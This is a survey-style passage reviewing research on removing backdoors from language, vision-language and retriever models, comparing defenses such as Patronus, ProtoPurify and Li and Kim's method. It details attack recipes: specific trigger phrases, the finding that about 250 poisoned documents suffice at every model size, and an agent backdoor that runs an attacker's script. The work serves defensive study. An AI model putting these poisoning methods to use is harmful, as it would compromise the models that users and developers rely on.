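The result depends heavily on how researchers compute $J$. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors that needed four kinds of check. They searched for the exact string "MY NAME IS BOB", ran a language detector for switches to French or German, tested whether the text was all upper case or all lower case, and had a second model judge whether it was positive or negative. A clean model will often write something positive but almost never that exact string. They also generated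 only the model's most likely continuation, so a backdoor that worked in a fifth of randomly sampled answers could score zero.

Harmful answers are even harder to interpret, because a defense can cause them. *Plato's Form* found that pruning sometimes raised ASR, probably because it damaged the model's safety training. A higher ASR in such a test doesn't mean that the backdoor grew stronger.

The measured effect on clean performance also depends on the test. Li and Kim backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat with a BadNets attack that makes the model insult the user. The model's score on the MMLU exam hardly changed, from 46.35 to 46.67, but its score on grade-school arithmetic fell from 22.97 to 13.57. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 6.27 to 3.52. Their defense raised the MT-Bench score to 5.68, still 0.59 below the original model's.

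### OpenBackdoor and text classifiers

Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced OpenBackdoor, an early toolkit with 12 attacks and 5 defenses, in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022). They mainly tested BERT, a small pretrained model that users adapt to tasks such as sorting film reviews. All five defenses look for poisoned training examples or suspicious inputs and don't edit the model's weights, so the toolkit's defense tables don't measure purification.

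Models trained without any poisoned examples give a useful baseline for attack success rate (ASR). Cui and colleagues poisoned 10% of SST-2, a set of short film reviews labeled positive or negative, then removed every poisoned example and trained new models on the rest. ASR was still 12.28% for triggers made of rare words, 15.35% for an added sentence, 32.46% for an unusual sentence structure and 29.02% for a change of writing style. These models had no backdoor, but they made ordinary mistakes, and rewriting a review to fit a structure or style can also change its meaning. A purified classifier with an ASR of 30% on a style trigger may therefore have no backdoor left, while the same figure on a rare-word trigger suggests that some of the backdoor remains.

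Cui and colleagues tested one form of purification, fine-tuning backdoored models on clean data. They used SST-2 and IMDB, a larger set of longer film reviews. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Attack | Poisoned on SST-2, no fine-tuning | Poisoned on SST-2, fine-tuned on IMDB | Poisoned on IMDB, fine-tuned on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | 100% | 16.81% | 100% |
| SOS | 100% | 10.54% | 93.09% |
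| EP | 100% | 20.18% | 100% |
| LWP | 90.06% | 61.02% | 90.57% |
| LWS | 100% | 77.08% | 94.41% |
| TrojanLM | 97.26% | 92.72% | 70.07% |

They conclude that fine-tuning on a larger dataset erases most of these backdoors. This overstates the result, since three of the six still worked at least 61% of the time. IMDB reviews are also about 12 times as long as SST-2 reviews, and a trigger may have less influence in a long text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more training from that of longer test inputs.

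### Backdoors that survive a change of task

An attacker can also backdoor a general-purpose encoder such as BERT before anyone chooses a task for it. The attacker trains the encoder to map any text containing a trigger to one fixed vector, much as Latent Backdoor does with images, so a classifier that a user adds later tends to give all triggered texts the same label.

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes these backdoors as remaining intact through later fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues found more mixed results when they fine-tuned two publicly released backdoored encoders on four tasks and averaged ASR over five runs. The NeuBA encoder reached 73.40% on film reviews and 79.81% on hate speech, but only 2.05% on news topics and 0.98% on spam. The POR encoder kept a strong backdoor only on film reviews, at 68.95%. The news task had by far the most training data and the spam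 task had the longest texts, so the backdoor may have weakened for different reasons on the two tasks. A defense tested only on news or spam would have had almost no backdoor to remove.

Patronus searches for the trigger words because these stay the same however much the user's fine-tuning changes the weights. In a clean BERT model, adding a trigger word hardly changed a text's vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 between the vectors with and without the trigger. In a backdoored model, that average was 0.08, and different texts with the same trigger had nearly identical vectors, with a similarity of 0.99.

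The search therefore looks for words that pull unrelated texts together and away from their clean versions. Words can't change gradually as pixels can, so Patronus estimates which replacement would help most:

$$\tilde t=\arg\min_{w\in\mathcal V}\ (e_w-e_t)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_t}\mathcal L$$

Here $t$ is the current candidate, $e_t$ is the vector that represents it, $\mathcal V$ is the vocabulary, and $\mathcal L$ is small when texts with the same candidate trigger cluster together. After the search finds likely triggers, Patronus trains the encoder to resist them and screens inputs for them.

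Across 15 models and nine tasks, Zhao and colleagues report a detection recall of at least 98.3% and an attack success rate about equal to that of clean models. Part of that protection comes from screening inputs, so these results don't measure purification alone. The search for triggers uses a list of 7,000 words, which suits rare words but gives no obvious way to find triggers based on sentence structure or writing style.

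### From Sleeper Agents to tests on chat models

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that standard safety training can leave a language model's backdoor in place. *Simulate and Eliminate*, a later purification paper, names two kinds of training that failed: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. These failures resemble that of clean fine-tuning on image models.

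When the defender knows the trigger, *Simulate and Eliminate* fine-tunes the model to overwrite the attacker's response. When the trigger is unknown, it first simulates one and then does the same. *Plato's Form* notes that the defender still needs to know what output the attacker wants, which someone who has just downloaded a model usually doesn't know.

Li and Kim tested a purification method that needs neither the trigger nor the output. They followed the attack set-ups of *BackdoorLLM*, the language-model toolkit mentioned earlier, and used five attacks:

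- BadNets inserts the word "BadMagic" at a random position.
- VPI puts "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of the prompt.
- Sleeper uses "Current year: 2024", a trigger taken from *Sleeper Agents*.
- MTBA uses one of these three triggers at random.
- CTBA combines several triggers.

Their method plants new backdoors in the suspect model in order to learn where backdoors tend to form. It makes six pairs of copies. One copy in each pair trains on clean examples, and the other trains on the same examples plus poisoned ones with a new trigger and behaviour. The difference between their weights, $\Delta_i$, estimates what the poison changed. The method then scores each channel $j$, a small group of related weights, by

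$$s_j=\frac1N\sum_{i}\|\Delta_{i,j}\|_2+\lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<\ell}\max\big(0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{\ell,j})\big)$$

The first term is large if the poison changed the channel a lot, and the second is large if different backdoors changed it in the same direction. The method resets the highest-scoring channels and fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples.

The table gives average ASR over the five attacks when the backdoor makes Llama 2 refuse requests. In the "adapter" columns, the defender can change only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights that people often train and share in place of a full model.

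| Defense | 7B, all weights | 13B, all weights | 7B, adapter | 13B, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 87.7% | 82.0% | 87.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.7% | 87.8% | 52.3% | 69.9% |
| Pruning | 65.8% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 87.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 45.6% | 61.8% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 43.6% | 68.1% | – | – |
| CROW | 51.4% | 68.4% | – | – |
| Li and Kim's method | 6.7% | 26.5% | 10.8% | 12.9% |

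CROW, an earlier method, fine-tunes a model to keep its internal representations consistent from layer to layer, because triggers tend to disrupt that consistency. Li and Kim's method clearly did better than the others in this test. On the Sleeper trigger, it cut ASR from 63.3% to 8.4% on the 7B model and from 83.1% to 26.6% on the 13B model, while fine-tuning all the weights left ASR at 68.5% and 81.3%. These backdoors are new and reuse only the trigger, so the results don't show whether the method would work on the original *Sleeper Agents* models.

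Their other main test, in which the backdoor makes the model hostile, provides much weaker evidence. On both models, the Sleeper and MTBA attacks had an ASR of at most 6.5% before any defense, so the defenses had little to reduce.

The idea of a signature shared by all backdoors also has less support than the main results suggest. In a test on BadNets, scoring channels only by the size of the change left an ASR of 10.26%, compared with 10.66% for the full score. Scoring them only by whether the changes agreed left an ASR of 77.04%. The agreement term helped the model keep about half a point more of its general ability, but it did not help remove the backdoor. Using more practice backdoors did help, reducing ASR from 40.91% with one to 10.66% with six.

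### ProtoPurify and its six baselines

ProtoPurify, the method in *Plato's Form*, also subtracts the weights of a clean-trained model from those of a backdoored one. It does this in advance, on a clean base model, and averages the differences into "prototypes" that the defender can reuse. For a suspect model, the defender picks the prototype most similar to the model's overall change from its base weights. The method then splits the change in each weight matrix into separate components and shrinks those that match the prototype:

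$$\lambda_i^*=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)\,\lambda_i & \text{if component } i \text{ matches the prototype}\\ \lambda_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the size of a component and $\alpha$ is the strength of the defense. The method leaves the model's lowest layers unchanged, since editing them reduces accuracy more than editing higher layers does. Like OrthoPurify, it needs the original base weights.

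Wanda prunes weights that contribute little on clean prompts. BEEAR looks for the shift that a backdoor causes in the model's internal representations and trains the model to resist it. *Lethe* (2025) trains a small model on clean data and merges it into the suspect model. It also adds relevant text to each prompt, so it isn't purely a purification method. Its researchers compared it with fine-tuning, NAD, CROW and three other methods.

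The main test covered five classification datasets and four attacks. The table gives averages for four of the methods on Llama 3 8B over the 20 combinations of dataset and attack.

| Defense | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 24.3% | 50.4% |
| CROW | 35.5% | 65.1% |
| *Lethe* | 25.7% | 68.1% |
| ProtoPurify | 10.1% | 80.9% |

ProtoPurify has by far the best averages, but its abstract overstates the results by putting ASR below 10% and the accuracy loss below 3%. Across Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, ASR was below 10% in only 16 of 40 cases, and the worst was 33.1%. The average accuracy loss was under 3 points on both models, but accuracy rose or fell much more on some tasks. Llama 3 lost 9.1 points on one grammar task and gained 19.7 on another task, because the attack had left the victim model with only 44.6% accuracy there.

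The fine-tuning baseline looks badly set up. After fine-tuning, one model answered only 2.0% of questions correctly on a task with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%. The model had presumably stopped answering in the expected format, so its low ASR of 14.1% is not evidence that fine-tuning removed the backdoor.

The tests on conversations are more convincing, because ProtoPurify used prototypes from the classification tasks and faced two attacks that were not in the classification tests. ASR on those attacks fell from 59.5–82.7% to 6.0–8.5% across four cases. The clean score changed by less than 5 points in three of the cases. In the fourth, it rose from 55.0% to 87.5%, which again suggests that the victim model was damaged before purification.

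*Plato's Form* also reports that ProtoPurify lowered the accuracy of models with no backdoor by 1.6 points on one dataset and 2.6 on another. As $\alpha$ increased toward 1, ASR kept falling and accuracy stayed fairly high, but accuracy collapsed once $\alpha$ went above 1. A defender can therefore choose a value between 0.9 and 1 without knowing the trigger. Purifying a model takes 5 to 10 minutes, not counting the one-time training of the practice models.

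### Whether removing one backdoor removes others

If different backdoors change a model in similar ways, a defender might be able to weaken an unknown backdoor by planting a known one and removing it. Bouger and colleagues tested part of this idea on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They planted up to eight backdoors in each model, each triggered by three rare words, and then trained the model to ignore one of the triggers. This training took 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, and 1% of the examples contained that trigger.

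On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that change letter case also removed the French one. Training on clean text alone removed none of the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the effect. But removing other backdoors hardly affected the two that print a fixed sentence. The effect also extended to backdoors planted earlier, during pretraining. In Gaperon, a model family whose developers had planted French and German backdoors at that stage, removing one also removed the other.

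To explain which backdoors fall together, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each part of the network moved during a removal. For text with trigger $b$, they compared the removal of another backdoor $b'$ with the removal of $b$ itself:

$$\text{CASD}=\big\|\bar d_{b'}(\mathcal D_b)-\bar d_b(\mathcal D_b)\big\|_1$$

Each $\bar d$ gives the average movement of every attention head and feed-forward block. A smaller distance went with a lower ASR, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 on Llama 3.1 8B. Some of that correlation may arise because each point is one training step and both numbers tend to fall as training continues. The removals that failed to spread stayed at a large distance throughout, which is more useful evidence than the correlation.

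All the main triggers were odd groups of three words, so the models may have learned to ignore any such group. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and tested one backdoor triggered by ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French backdoor, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one.

Bouger and colleagues write that all the trained models stayed within half a point of the originals, but their own figures show larger losses. Qwen3-8B fell from 74.7 to 70.0 on MMLU while they planted the backdoors, and then to between 69.5 and 69.8 after each removal. After clean training with no removal, it scored 69.9, so removal lowered the score very little. They attribute the earlier drop to continued pretraining on new text, not to the backdoors. This is plausible, but every later model started from the same backdoored one, so the drop would appear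 in all of them whatever its cause. A twin model that was never poisoned, the control that Xu and colleagues use in *TARE*, would separate the two explanations.

A test on a text retriever, the model that finds documents for an AI search agent, gives a reason for caution about the whole strategy. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) backdoored a retriever and then adapted BPO, an image defense that plants a known backdoor and removes it. In one version, the known backdoor worked on all the training pairs tested after it was planted and on none after it was removed, but the original backdoor survived. They also showed that an attacker can use a limited version of this procedure to make a backdoor harder to detect.

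The same study fine-tuned the retriever for 5 to 30 passes over 27,500 clean examples. It measured F1, which compares the words in the agent's final answer with those in the correct one. Before the defense, F1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, was 54.0 on clean questions and 25.6 on triggered ones. After fine-tuning, the best F1 on triggered questions was 25.5, at 5 passes, and longer training brought no consistent improvement. Pruning 30% of the weights before fine-tuning made no difference. These runs all used the same learning rate, though, and on image models a higher learning rate sometimes succeeded where a lower one failed.

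### How far the studies agree

The studies with generative models or retrievers overlap only slightly.

| Study | Models | What the defense uses | Existing methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Kim | Llama 2, Mistral and CodeLlama, 7B to 13B | About 200 clean examples for repair, plus practice backdoors | Fine-tuning, pruning, fine-pruning, rounding, CROW |
| *Plato's Form* | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Original weights and reusable practice models | Fine-tuning, Wanda, NAD, BEEAR, CROW, *Lethe* |
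| Bouger and colleagues | Six models, 1B to 8B | A known trigger and about 84 million tokens | None |
| *Backdoor in the Loop* | Retrievers | 27,500 clean examples | Fine-tuning, pruning, BPO |

No purification method performed best in more than one of these studies. Li and Kim's method and ProtoPurify each won a comparison run by its own developers, and neither team tested the other's method. Both methods train models with and without practice backdoors and subtract the weights, so that shared step has somewhat more support than either method as a whole.

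CROW was unreliable in both comparisons. On Llama 3, the ASR after CROW ranged from 0% to 80.4%, and in Li and Kim's refusal tests on the 7B model it ranged from 21.9% to 88.7%. Li and Kim's fine-tuning was too weak to affect the backdoor when it trained all the weights, while the fine-tuning in *Plato's Form* ruined many of the models. Neither study gives a trade-off curve for fine-tuning, which would show whether some setting between these extremes works.

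Larger models may be harder to purify. Every defense in Li and Kim's refusal test left a higher ASR on the 13B model than on the 7B one. But that comparison covers only two sizes of one model family, and the attacks were slightly stronger on the larger model.

The effect of tuning method is less clear. Fine-tuning an adapter removed more of the backdoor than fine-tuning all the weights, but it also used a learning rate 20 times as high. On the 13B model, Li and Kim's method left 12.9% ASR when it could change only the adapter and 26.5% when it could change the whole model. One possible reason the defender with less access did better is that the method zeroed 40% of the adapter's feed-forward updates but reset only 8% of the corresponding channels in the full model. The comparison leaves out the option of discarding a suspect adapter, which would remove any backdoor it contains along with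 whatever useful training it added.

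## Which differences explain the gap between small and large models

Several methods that remove backdoors from a CIFAR-10 classifier do badly on ImageNet-1K, vision-language models or chat models. A large checkpoint differs from a small classifier in its data, architecture, outputs and compute requirements, and most studies change all of these at once. A shortage of clean data, an unfamiliar architecture or a harder trigger search could make purification fail. The number of poisoned examples, an unknown later task and high compute requirements mainly affect how well a benchmark can measure purification. Size alone could also matter, and a few studies come close to isolating its effect.

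### Model size on its own

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and poisoned 0.1% of that text. The backdoor makes a model run the attacker's script when a request includes a file path containing the word "anthropic". They then gave all the models the same clean post-training, which turned them into agents that type commands into a terminal.

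Hu and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts at every triggered request and counted a success if any attempt contained the malicious command. The final ASR was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Models trained without poison never produced the command.

Larger models may have learned this backdoor better, or they may have retained it better during post-training. Hu and colleagues suspect better retention, but their results don't show which explanation is right. The models hadn't learned the agent format before post-training, so ASR was low at every size and can't serve as a useful baseline. Ordinary post-training is also meant to teach skills, so it isn't a purification method.

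Other studies disagree about whether larger models are easier to backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) compared models of 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters and found that backdoors in the larger ones held up better when the prompt's wording changed. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), BadNets at a 1% poisoning rate failed on the two smaller of three vision transformers. But *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that a simple BadNets text trigger reliably took hold in a model of 0.5 billion parameters and worked much less well at 1.5 billion. Clean fine-tuning then removed it completely from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, though triggers that the attacker had optimized survived.

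There are few purification results at different model sizes. Li and Kim's results on two sizes of Llama 2 are only weak evidence that larger models are harder to purify. OrthoPurify, the method in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, cut the ASR of BadNets and TrojVLM to zero on LLaVA-13B and Qwen3-VL-4B, as it had on LLaVA-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. It also worked when the attacker had fine-tuned all of LLaVA-7B's parameters. Large models can therefore be purified, but the tests on LLaVA-13B, Qwen3-VL-4B and the fully fine-tuned LLaVA-7B didn't include older methods such as ANP.

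### Too little clean data

The usual 5% sample of CIFAR-10 includes 250 images of each class, so it covers the model's whole task.

Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Five percent of that is 13 billion tokens, or about 7.7 million documents of the length they used for poisoning. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 75 years to check them. If the defender skipped the check and drew the sample at random from a corpus with 250 poisoned documents, the "clean" data would include about 12 of them. In Verma and colleagues' tests on CLIP, even five poisoned pairs in the clean data kept a backdoor partly working.

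In practice, defenders have far less clean data. Li and Kim used about 200 clean examples for repair. Even at 1,000 tokens each, they would be less than 0.0001% of a 260-billion-token corpus. A user who needs the model for one task can collect examples of that task, but a general-purpose chat model has no single task to sample. *Plato's Form* lists ten earlier defenses, out of 14, that require task-specific data.

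If poor coverage is the problem, more clean data should help, and methods that use no data should be unaffected. Schneider and colleagues' results fit the first prediction, since fine-tuning needed about 40% of ImageNet-1K's training set to remove their backdoor without losing too much accuracy.

The second prediction fails. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) introduced CLP, which uses only the model's weights to find channels that are too sensitive to small changes in the input. On CIFAR-10, CLP lowered ASR about as much as ANP and NAD, which used 500 clean images. On Qwen3-VL, an adapted version of CLP left ASR above 93% in all 12 tests. A shortage of data can't explain that failure, because CLP needs no data. A poor adaptation might explain it, since the adapted version scored channels by the overall size of their weights and used one fixed threshold.

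Small samples are also sometimes enough, depending on the attack. With 1,000 clean examples, plain fine-tuning cut WaNet's ASR on Qwen3-VL captioning from 99.8% to 4.9% with no loss in CIDEr. Fine-pruning with the same number removed SSBA and VLOOD from the question-answering version and changed its clean score by about a point, but it left TrojVLM's ASR at 99.8%.

Gaps in the clean data's coverage therefore explain lost abilities better than they explain surviving backdoors. However, these vision-language backdoors were all learned during brief fine-tuning, and removing one learned during pretraining might take far more clean data.

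### Layers that transformers lack

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the output $z_c$ of each channel $c$:

$$\text{BN}(z_c)=\gamma_c\,\frac{z_c-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}+\beta_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and the network learns $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$. A pruning method can use the statistics these layers store from training to tell how each channel normally behaves, and it can scale the channel up or down through the single number $\gamma_c$. Transformers usually have layer normalization instead, which computes its statistics separately for each token or image patch and stores none from training.

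That is why ANP and two other pruning methods, which Wu and colleagues identify as EP and BNP, can't run on ViT-B/16. The problem has little to do with size, since they also can't run on ConvNeXt-tiny, a fairly small convolutional network.

A pruning method may work less well when adapted to act on other parts of a network. *BadPatches* (2025) adapted fine-pruning to a vision transformer that sends each image patch to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Pruning neurons inside the experts lowered ASR by at most 2.4%, whatever the pruning rate. Fine-tuning afterward brought ASR down to 3.8% for one attack, but it stayed at 31.4% for an attack designed around how the model chooses experts. *BadPatches* attributes this to the backdoor sharing neurons with ordinary image features.

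Backdoors can also partly survive pruning in small networks. When Liu and colleagues pruned three small networks until accuracy had dropped by 4%, ASR fell from 99% to 0% for face recognition but only from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. *BadPatches* relies on earlier papers for its comparison with conventional networks, so the difference could come from the architecture, the attack or both.

It is also unclear which part of a transformer to prune. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tried masking individual dimensions of the vectors that pass through each block, and calls this a preliminary investigation. It suggests that the matrices used to compute attention might be better targets.

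ANP's failure on Qwen3-VL is weak evidence against pruning transformers, because the perturbations may have been too small to expose the backdoor. They were limited to 0.012, compared with 0.4 in Wu and Wang's main CIFAR-10 experiments.

### Searching for a trigger in text

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger through gradual adjustments, one target class at a time. This method is hard to apply to a language model because words can't be adjusted gradually and there is no short list of possible targets. The attacker might want the model to produce an insult, switch languages or output a particular command.

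Zhao and colleagues report that direct gradient searches over text often stall or fail to converge. Language models also split rare words into pieces, so a search over the pieces can produce strings that aren't words. Patronus avoids such strings by searching over whole words, but its list of 7,000 words can form 343 billion ordered three-word sequences, the kind of trigger that Bouger and colleagues planted.

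Patronus's high detection rate shows that searching text for triggers is possible, even without a list of targets, when the trigger is a word and the backdoor has a recognizable effect inside the model. Searching is plausibly still difficult for style-based triggers and for chat models with unknown target outputs, but this is largely untested.

Trigger search can't explain the whole gap. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning fail on some large models even though neither involves searching for a trigger. The vision-language tests used image triggers, which a defender could still search for pixel by pixel.

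### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size in an experiment with 72 models. They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. For the two smaller sizes, they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text. They trained every combination three times.

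Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

The table converts this result into percentages, using an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document. The last column shows how many documents an attacker would plant at 0.1%, the lowest poisoning rate in BackdoorBench.

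| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

A benchmark that started at a poisoning rate of 0.1% would miss the range where these attacks begin to work. On the largest model, that rate would use about 620 times as much poisoned data as the attacker needed. Comparing models at the same rate would also be misleading, since the largest would receive about 22 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

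The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, they needed about the same number of poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Of the six explanations, this one has the best evidence about attacks, but that evidence doesn't show why purification fails. Backdoors planted at low poisoning rates were harder for some methods to remove on CIFAR-10, and the same might hold for language models. Souly and colleagues didn't test any purification methods. They found only that further clean pretraining slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. The vision-language models that ANP failed to repair had poisoning rates of 10% to 30%, so a low rate can't explain those failures.

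### When nobody has chosen the task

For an encoder backdoored before anyone has chosen its task, Zhao and colleagues write the attacker's goal as

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{x}\sum_i \ell_E\big(M(x\oplus t_i;\theta),\,v_i\big)+\sum_x \ell_U\big(M(x;\theta)\big)$$

where $M$ turns a text into a vector, $t_i$ is a trigger and $v_i$ is the vector that the attacker wants it to produce. The second term keeps the encoder useful on clean text. The formula contains no class labels, so a benchmark can't calculate ASR until someone adds a classifier for a particular task.

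If the downstream task matters, a single backdoored encoder should look dangerous on some tasks and harmless on others. Cui and colleagues observed this with NeuBA, whose backdoor remained strong on hate speech but almost disappeared on spam. An average over tasks would therefore depend heavily on which tasks the benchmark included.

An alternative is to measure how far a trigger moves the encoder's vector before anyone picks a task. This would show whether purification had weakened the trigger's effect on the encoder, but not whether the remaining effect could change a later classifier's answer. The problem doesn't arise for the LLaVA and chat-model backdoors described earlier, because their attackers chose the output in advance.

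### The cost of a fair test

On LLaVA-7B with a BadNets backdoor, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports 46 seconds of GPU time for OrthoPurify, about 25 minutes for fine-tuning, 29 minutes for fine-pruning and 2.6 hours for ANP. Running ANP at ten strengths with three random seeds would take about 78 hours for one victim model. The 2,798 runs by Abad and colleagues averaged about an hour and a half each, and repeating them all ten times would take more than four and a half years of computing time.

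A never-poisoned twin takes relatively little compute to train if the attacker only fine-tuned the model, because the researcher can repeat the fine-tuning without poison. It takes much more if the backdoor came from pretraining. Training compute grows roughly with parameter count times token count, so a twin of Souly and colleagues' 13B model would need about 470 times as much compute as a twin of their 600M model.

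Large models need more compute, which should lead to fewer repeated runs and less tuning, and there are direct signs of both. The OrthoPurify experiments used 500 clean examples for ANP on LLaVA but only 128 on Qwen3-VL because of its computing demands. Hu and colleagues trained their main poisoned models with three seeds each, but ran the never-poisoned baselines and the tests at lower poisoning rates only once.
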